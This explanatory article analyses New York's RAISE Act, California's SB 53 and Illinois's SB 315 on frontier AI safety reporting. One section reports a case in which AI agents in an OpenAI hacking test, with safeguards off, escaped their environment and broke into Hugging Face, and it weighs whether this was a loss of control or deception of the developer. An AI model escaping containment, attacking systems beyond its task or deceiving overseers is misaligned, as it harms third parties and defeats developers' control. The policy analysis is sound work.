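# New York's RAISE Act and the spread of California's SB 53 model to other states

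## How did New York's bill come to resemble California's law?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates the developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its wording comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own, quite different bill three and a half months earlier. That bill came to resemble California's law later, through a negotiation between the legislature and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul.

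Both laws apply to "frontier models". Developers train an AI model by running many calculations on data, and models trained with more calculations tend to be more capable. Lawmakers use the number of calculations as a rough measure of danger, partly because a company can estimate it before training starts. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (the law's text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The count includes later training, such as the fine-tuning that adapts a finished model to new tasks. Whoever trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

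### What SB 53 requires

Most of those duties depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that a model gives out if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere.

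SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, and security against theft of unreleased models. Each company sets its own thresholds, but the law penalizes it if it doesn't follow its framework.

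SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Such use may begin long before a model is released to the public.

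Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
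- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Its new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

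### The bill New York passed in June 2025

The RAISE Act's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had started from a different list of requirements. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, quotes a memo in which Bores named four things AI labs need to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

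Both houses passed S6953-B, the last print of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which measured a company's size by its spending. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, valued at average published American cloud prices. A frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The definition also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained using a larger model or its output to have similar capabilities, if their own computing cost more than $5 million.

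The June 2025 bill used the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk", and defined it as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from one of the same four classes of weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish it with redactions, put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill also forbade large developers to deploy any frontier model whose use or release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

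New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript, records that the Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025 by 58 votes to 1, with Senator Cooney against. Gounardes, the only senator to speak on it, said it would become "the first law in the country to require these safety plans". The Assembly passed it the same day. But Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, shows that it did not reach Hochul until 9 December, ten weeks after California enacted its law.

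The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists an annual outside audit and a section protecting employees among the provisions that Hochul's 2026 amendments removed, but an earlier revision had already dropped both. They appear in the first print of the bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Gounardes introduced on 27 March. That print required a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish the report with any failures it listed. Amended prints followed on 3 June and 9 June, and the second, S6953-B, contains neither provision.

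MultiState gives the correct sequence of events. It also reports Bores's explanation that the employee section was removed because his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. So two of the four items in Bores's memo had been dropped before the bill passed, and Hochul had no part in removing them. The audit has since returned in a separate bill on third-party verification, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), of 29 July 2026.

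The fines had also changed in the spring. The March print capped them at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, and at 15 percent for repeat violations. For a developer that had spent $200 million, those caps equal the $10 million and $30 million in the June 2025 bill. For one that had spent $1 billion, the March print would have allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation, five times the June limit.

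### From counterproposal to signature

A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature agrees to pass specified changes in its next session. These changes, called chapter amendments, range from small corrections to complete rewrites, and Hochul asked for a complete rewrite. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), in the New York politics magazine City & State, reports that she first proposed replacing the sponsors' entire bill with a text nearly identical to SB 53. She treated this as her best offer. Legislators could not accept giving up so much, and negotiations stalled for a while.

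Hochul held the stronger position. She had until the end of the year to act, and MultiState reports that she threatened a veto if there was no compromise. The compromise took SB 53 as its base, so the sponsors bargained over what to add to California's text instead of which parts of their own to keep. That probably explains much of the final law's shape. The sponsors had to negotiate to restore any provision of the June 2025 bill that had no Californian counterpart, and most of those provisions were left out.

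Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but objected in her approval memo that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She wrote that the agreed changes would add published frameworks with standardized criteria.

The objection has some merit, because S6953-B relied on words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" without saying how to apply them, whereas SB 53 at least lists what a framework must discuss. But it doesn't explain the whole rewrite, since a $100 million threshold for computing costs and a $30 million fine are both specific. Berman and Oberfield, two lawyers in New York, attribute the softer terms to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties.

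The bill Hochul signed that day was still the June 2025 version, word for word. The replacement was a separate measure, introduced in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026 and in the Senate two days later as S8828, or New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026). It repeals the June article and replaces it with a new one. The opening findings and the definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk match California's almost word for word. SB 53 lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" and climate science among the benefits of AI for Californians. New York's list keeps the wildfire item and changes climate science to climate modeling. Hochul signed the final law on 27 March 2026.

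S6953-B was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026. The amendment moving that date to 1 January 2027 became law eight days later, and S8828 as introduced has no clause making the change retroactive. Going by the dates alone, the June text, with its release ban and $30 million fines, was nominally in force from 19 to 27 March. This probably has no practical consequence, because it is hard to imagine the attorney general suing under a text that the governor and the legislature had already agreed to repeal.

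### What the rewrite took out

| | First print, March 2025 | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a developer's size | More than $100 million in total computing costs | More than $100 million in total computing costs | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate coverage |
| Threshold of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
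| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Annual outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Section protecting employees | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The largest loss was the ban on releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk. Under the June 2025 bill, S6953-B, a developer could have published every required document and still broken the law by releasing the model. The ban applied whatever the developer believed about the risk, although MultiState describes it as applying to a model that the developer itself had determined to be too dangerous. The attorney general could have sought an injunction before any harm occurred. The ban also covered a company's own use of a model, because the bill defined "deploy" to include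 any use except training, testing or complying with the law.

It is unclear how a judge would have applied the bill's standard of unreasonable risk. There is no agreed way to measure the chance that a given model helps someone kill a hundred people, and the bill did not say how high a chance was unreasonable. Hochul's complaint about specificity is most persuasive on this point.

Under the final law, a company's own framework determines whether it may release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. If the developer's framework rules out releasing a model with that capability, releasing it breaks the law. If the framework permits release with certain precautions, the developer may release the model once it has taken them and published a summary of its assessment. A developer can also change its framework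 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a developer for violating its framework, but the law sets no minimum for what the developer must commit to in it.

Dropping the cost test changed which developers have to make such promises. City & State points to developers that have raised millions or billions from investors but have little or no revenue, and to companies in China and elsewhere that generally earn less. The June 2025 bill would have fully covered a start-up that spent $300 million training a frontier model before it had a product to sell. Under the final law, that start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework. Even those duties have little enforcement behind them, because the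 clause on fines in both New York's and California's laws names only large frontier developers.

MultiState says both tests catch the most advanced developers, which is right for established companies with billions in sales. Revenue is also easier to check because it appears in a company's accounts, whereas the June 2025 bill relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate of its computing costs. But the revenue test works less well for newcomers and foreign firms. It also takes effect late, since a company whose sales take off in one year becomes a large frontier developer only in the next.

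Distillation can put much of a frontier model's ability into a model that takes far fewer operations to train. The June bill had a clause covering distilled models, but under the final law such a model counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The June clause applied only to large developers, meaning those that had already spent $100 million on frontier models. It would have covered the big laboratories' own compact models and copies by rivals with comparable budgets. Neither version would have covered a small firm that copied a leading model for $6 million.

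Two less conspicuous deletions limit what the state can learn from companies. S6953-B let the attorney general demand the safety protocol almost unredacted. The final law requires a company to keep the redacted material for five years but gives the state no express right to see it. The June 2025 bill also defined a reportable "safety incident" broadly enough to include the theft of a model's weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the wording taken from California, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only once it has led to death or injury, when a warning is much less useful to the state.

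Some of the borrowed text is stricter than what it replaced. Catastrophic risk, which replaced critical harm, begins at more than 50 casualties instead of 100. It also includes a model's escape from control, which critical harm did not list separately. A model no longer has to cost $100 million to count as a frontier model, a change that will matter more as computing gets cheaper. The quarterly summaries on internal use and the duties on smaller frontier developers are also new.

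### What the sponsors won back

The sponsors presented the outcome as a victory over the counterproposal. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), their press release from the day of the December signing, lists ways New York's law would go beyond SB 53, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a new state office to enforce the law, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The sponsors had also changed the main sentence of the framework requirement. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The difference could matter in court because a company can describe an approach without committing to any particular practice.

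Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country" in an interview with City & State. Bores made the narrower claim that the negotiation had shown SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what people in the industry were saying. Berman and Oberfield thought the new law went no further in substance than California's. The text supports the sponsors on that point, because its shorter deadline and its office with power to write rules are substantive changes. But the law is weaker than the sponsors' own June bill, because they gave up the only provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market and accepted a 90% cut in the maximum fine.

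## What does New York's final law add to California's?

A company that already publishes a frontier AI framework for California has little new to publish for New York, and most of New York's additions concern the company's dealings with the regulator. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by another firm, Wiley, calls some of New York's other provisions "a marked departure". New York's regulator is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

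| | SB 53 (California) | Final law (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| Changing the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer tells the state | DIGIT must agree |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Charge for the cost of regulation | None | Large frontier developers share it |
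| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; also $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Power to add reporting duties by rule | No | Yes |
| Exemption for academic research | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| First annual report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

### Faster incident reports

California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so a company could argue that it discovered an incident only when its internal investigation ended. New York gives developers 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The earlier of the two probably counts, because the second test would be pointless if a company could wait for a formal determination.

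Suppose a company checks its logs on a Monday morning and has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, then confirms the incident three weeks later. Its New York report is due on Thursday of the first week. Its California report is due 36 days after that Monday if "discovering" an incident means confirming it.

A report written in three days may contain little, so the law requires only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, and lets the developer amend the report later. Both states also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

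Either state may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. But New York requires a developer that reports under the federal standard to send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time. AGORA's copy of SB 53 has no such clause, so California could accept a federal standard under which it never receives the reports.

### Registration, fees and fines

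New York forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the registration section of the General Business Law, requires the company to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the reported facts change materially. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50%, so a public company without a majority owner has nobody to name.

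The filing requirement resembles a license, but the section that creates it gives DIGIT no express power to refuse or cancel a statement. Its main practical effect may be the list of filers that DIGIT must publish. Neither state's law names the companies it covers, so the list will show which developers accept that they are covered.

The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the law among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". It is unclear from the section whether the shares are equal or proportional to something such as revenue. If the department's DIGIT office cost $5 million a year and ten companies paid equally, each would owe $500,000. A company would not save money by refusing to register, even though the fine of $1,000 a day comes to only $365,000 a year, because DIGIT can also collect the unpaid share.

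The attorney general can seek much larger sums when a company commits a breach such as failing to report an incident or violating its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for each later one. A company that doesn't register may also face this penalty if a court counts the missing statement as a document that the company failed to "transmit".

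Even these fines are small for the companies they apply to. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million by definition, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of that and $3 million is less than 0.6%. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fines are 0.005% and 0.015%. Four violations could cost up to $4 million in California and up to $10 million in New York, if a New York court treated the last three as "subsequent". The law doesn't specify how to count subsequent violations.

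As in California, smaller frontier developers face no fine, even if they fail to report an incident.

### Exemptions, whistleblowers and new rules

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to researchers, and that exemption is not limited to research. SB 53 has neither exemption. The difference probably matters little for now, because few universities, if any, could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

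The lack of a whistleblower section in New York's law matters more. California bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must meet the hard standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway.

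Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labor law, which the RAISE Act's sponsors thought covered most of the same conduct. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James publicized a portal where tech workers can report dangerous or potentially illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The portal doesn't add any protection against dismissal.

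New York's most open-ended addition is DIGIT's power to write rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. Under section 1429, DIGIT may consider new reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The law's examples include requiring further information after an incident and requiring developers to send frameworks directly to the office. By contrast, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to accept a federal reporting standard. California's Department of Technology reviews definitions such as "frontier model" every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them.

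The further requirements that section 1429 describes all concern information, so DIGIT probably couldn't use the section to ban the release of dangerous models, as the June 2025 bill would have done, or to require the "kill switch" that Hochul raised in September. DIGIT also can't rewrite a definition that the legislature enacted. But it could plausibly require reports of events outside the definition of a critical safety incident, and a case from July 2026 suggests why it might want to.

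### Would the Hugging Face break-in have required a report?

That month OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs built on its models that carry out tasks by themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its test.

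New York's law was not yet in force, so applying it to this case is hypothetical, and a court might read the wording differently. But SB 53 was in force, and New York copied its definition of a critical safety incident without change.

The clause on model weights could apply to a break-in at a site that hosts models, but only if the weights belong to a frontier model and someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Nobody is known to have been hurt as a result of the Hugging Face break-in, so this clause would not have required a report.

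Another clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the definition of catastrophic risk lists, and they also seem to have evaded their developer's control. But a catastrophic risk most naturally "materializes" only when harm passes the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and nothing suggests that the break-in came close. The clause could also be read to cover any harm from an event of the listed kind. That would make almost every damaging cyberattack by an unsupervised frontier model reportable, which is hard to reconcile with a definition built around catastrophes.

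The clause on loss of control also applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. It otherwise seems to fit the case best, because the agents left the place where OpenAI meant to keep them. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's network and one patient had been physically harmed as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it. Neither this clause nor the one on catastrophic risk would have applied if the agents had destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone.

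The remaining kind of incident, deception, is the only one that requires no injury or damage. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Escaping from a test environment subverts a control, but an agent can do that without deceiving anybody. Whether the agents' conduct qualifies would depend on details such as whether they concealed what they were doing from OpenAI.

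The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when the incident began, but "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. On that reading, the exception doesn't apply. KQED similarly notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with the safeguards off encourages a model to defeat any controls it meets, including the developer's. If judges read "this behavior" more broadly, developers could avoid reporting more of the incidents that begin in tests.

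Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Agents that attack a real company without being told to are good evidence of that. A developer's objection that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attack would be weak, because catastrophic risk includes risk from developing a model and using it internally.

The deception clause may therefore have required a report, while the other three did not. But the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, which published the article, that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cyber incident they are involved in. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the deception clause covered this one. The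 article also overstates the law's exception for evaluations when it describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. The exception appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests designed to elicit the deception.

The Institute for Law & AI found the answer to the same question "far from clear", and noted that Illinois uses the same definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed this one to the EU's AI Office. Even without a mandatory report, California sued OpenAI over the attack in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

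New York's shorter deadline would have made a limited difference even if the incident had been reportable. The 72 hours would have started once OpenAI had enough facts to link the attack to its test, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then. Hugging Face could probably have reported the attack, because both states must accept incident reports from the public. But Hugging Face did not know at first where the attack had come from, and the regulator does not have to review reports from the public.

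### Who sees the reports

Reports to DIGIT do not become public, because New York, like California, exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. In the New York State Senate's print of the final law, S8828, the exemption mistakenly refers to summaries made under section 1421, although the drafters had moved that requirement to section 1422. A court would probably treat this as an error and keep the summaries confidential, but someone requesting them could argue that the exemption does not apply.

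DIGIT must produce its first annual report in 2028, with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed and recommendations for any changes it thinks the law needs. An incident in the law's first week could therefore stay out of public view for about a year, unless the developer or someone affected disclosed it. The report goes to the governor and legislative leaders, and the law doesn't expressly require DIGIT to publish it. Because there are so few large frontier developers, DIGIT may also find it hard to describe an incident usefully without identifying the company.

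The public learned the details of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators it gave access to. According to Mission Local, those investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately given what it knew and when. DIGIT would not be bound by such an agreement, but the statute does not expressly allow it to demand a company's records after an incident. It might have to use its rulemaking power to get more than the short initial statement.

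DIGIT may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which is broader than SB 53's list of recipients. Narayan proposes that New York share the reports securely with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. The reports would stay exempt from disclosure under New York's records law after DIGIT sent them, but whether another state had to release its copy would probably depend on that state's own law.

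### Preparations for 1 January 2027

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer and the former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. Spangler reports that he will oversee the law's introduction.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January to register, so they have about seven weeks to assemble the ownership information and the rest of the disclosure statement.

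On 17 November James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, led by Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division. The unit, which was still hiring then, will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), its other work covers laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on intimate images made or altered with AI. The unit will also draft policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office.

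DIGIT will receive the reports and fine companies that don't register, and ASSET will bring the larger cases in court. The law requires DIGIT only to consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, so ASSET may not see all of them.

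## Do the state laws now amount to a common standard?

Illinois has become the third state with such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and much of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as an "emerging de facto national standard" for transparency. That description is fair for what the largest developers must publish but harder to defend for enforcement, because New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws yet and California relied mainly on older statutes when it sued OpenAI.

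### What Illinois borrowed and what it added

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident from California. It also uses California's wording for the framework, in which a company describes how it "approaches" ten topics. It copies California's whistleblower section too, but goes further, amending the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect every employee who reports a violation in good faith, not only those who work on safety risks. At the signing, Governor Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

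Illinois took from New York the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the $3 million maximum for repeat violations, the disclosure statement and the fee that pays for the regulator. A company must renew its statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. DLA Piper observes that where the two earlier laws differed, Illinois generally chose the more robust version. Two exceptions are the word "approaches" and the lack of any express power for the regulator, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, to add reporting duties by rule.

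Illinois adds an annual third-party audit, an idea that New York and California had both dropped. The first version of the RAISE Act contained one, and a 2025 California Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required audits after a delay, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Under the Illinois law, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one if that is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

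The auditor must say whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Section 10 covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The 72-hour reporting duty is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company met it.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then releases one without the test. The auditor should find and report this. If the developer never promised the test, there may be no deviation to report, however dangerous the model is. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses these audits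 together with outside evaluations. In an outside evaluation, experts test what a model can do, which an Illinois auditor need not do.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from the public records law, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain them sometimes.

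### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

The framework and audit requirements both start in 2028, although DLA Piper gives that date only for the audit. Section 10(a) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework "beginning January 1, 2028". Registration and the fee start on 1 January 2027. The act sets no later date for transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower protections, so these should apply from the day it takes effect.

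In 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarize risk assessments made under its framework, but it will not require the framework itself until 2028. The gap matters little to companies that already have a framework for California. Illinois might even be able to fine such a company in 2027 for breaking that framework, because the penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and has no separate start date. The company would argue that Illinois cannot punish a breach of a framework it does not yet require, and a court might well agree.

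| | SB 53 (California) | Final law (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
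| Annual third-party audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Power to add reporting duties by rule | No | Yes | None stated |

### Bills that have not become law

Bills based on the same model in Michigan (HB 4668) and Massachusetts (S 2630) are at earlier stages of discussion, according to a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026. Michigan's bill would require outside audits, while the Massachusetts bill would only require companies to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators.

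Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, got further before it failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill used the threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. HB 286 also went beyond California's law by requiring a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

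In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had a Republican sponsor, Fiefia, and cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter probably contributed, although its timing alone is not enough to tell how many votes it changed. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and will enter the state Senate, where he could introduce the bill again.

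Virginia enacted a related law, SB 384, which according to DLA Piper directs state officials to study the feasibility of a system of independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would check AI companies. The law puts no duties on developers. Only California, New York and Illinois have enacted the full set of frontier duties.

### The same words and the same companies

The three laws share nearly the same core text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "core regulatory template". CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the European Union's code of practice for AI models and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, and found that all of them involve a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It also found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies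 already did. Part of the standard was therefore industry practice before any state enacted it.

In adopting the common wording, Illinois has also copied its defects. An event like the Hugging Face break-in would raise the same doubts in all three states about the definition of a critical safety incident. If a California court interpreted the definition, judges elsewhere could follow its reading but would not have to.

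The laws also cover nearly the same companies. A company that qualifies as a large frontier developer under California's law also qualifies in New York and Illinois, because the computing and revenue thresholds are identical. None of the three laws sets fines for smaller developers that fail to report an incident.

The laws could still differ in geographic reach. DLA Piper notes that New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California and Illinois set no general threshold for in-state activity. A chatbot used across the country easily meets New York's condition, but an unreleased model that a company trains and uses only in California may not. The company would have to give California a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using that model internally, but it might not have to give New York one.

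### Can a company comply once for all three states?

A company can largely meet the three states' publication requirements with one set of documents. A framework written in the detail that New York demands and posted on the company's website will also satisfy California and Illinois. One transparency report can also serve all three states if its risk summaries are in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. DLA Piper says such disclosures have national effects because anyone can read them. People in Texas can learn as much from a framework as people in New York, though Texas has no part in enforcing it.

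The strictest term can also take legal effect outside the state that wrote it. Suppose New York's "in detail" wording leads a company to replace a vague promise of "appropriate testing" with a promise to run four specific tests before each release. If the company has only that one framework, California can fine it for skipping one of the tests, even though SB 53 does not require them.

The effects of Illinois's audits could spread to other states in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a company skipped a promised test, the company has probably also broken the laws of California and New York. Those states' attorneys general will be able to read the published version of the report without hiring their own auditor. The developer may redact that version to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, which could make it less useful to them.

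The 72-hour deadline will probably become the practical limit for the whole country, because a company that has already told New York and Illinois about an incident gains little by waiting another twelve days to tell California. But the company would still have to report an incident covered by all three laws separately to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's DIGIT office, and both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. It would also have to register twice, pay two sets of fees and get DIGIT's consent to change New York's schedule for internal-use summaries.

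Some terms apply only in the state that enacted them. Illinois's whistleblower protections, for example, give an employee in New York no right to sue under New York law, even if the company opens one anonymous reporting channel for all its staff. If all three states fined a company for the same breach, the combined maximum would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. A company could run a single compliance program, mostly following New York's and Illinois's terms, but it would still answer to more than one regulator.

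### Has anyone enforced these laws?

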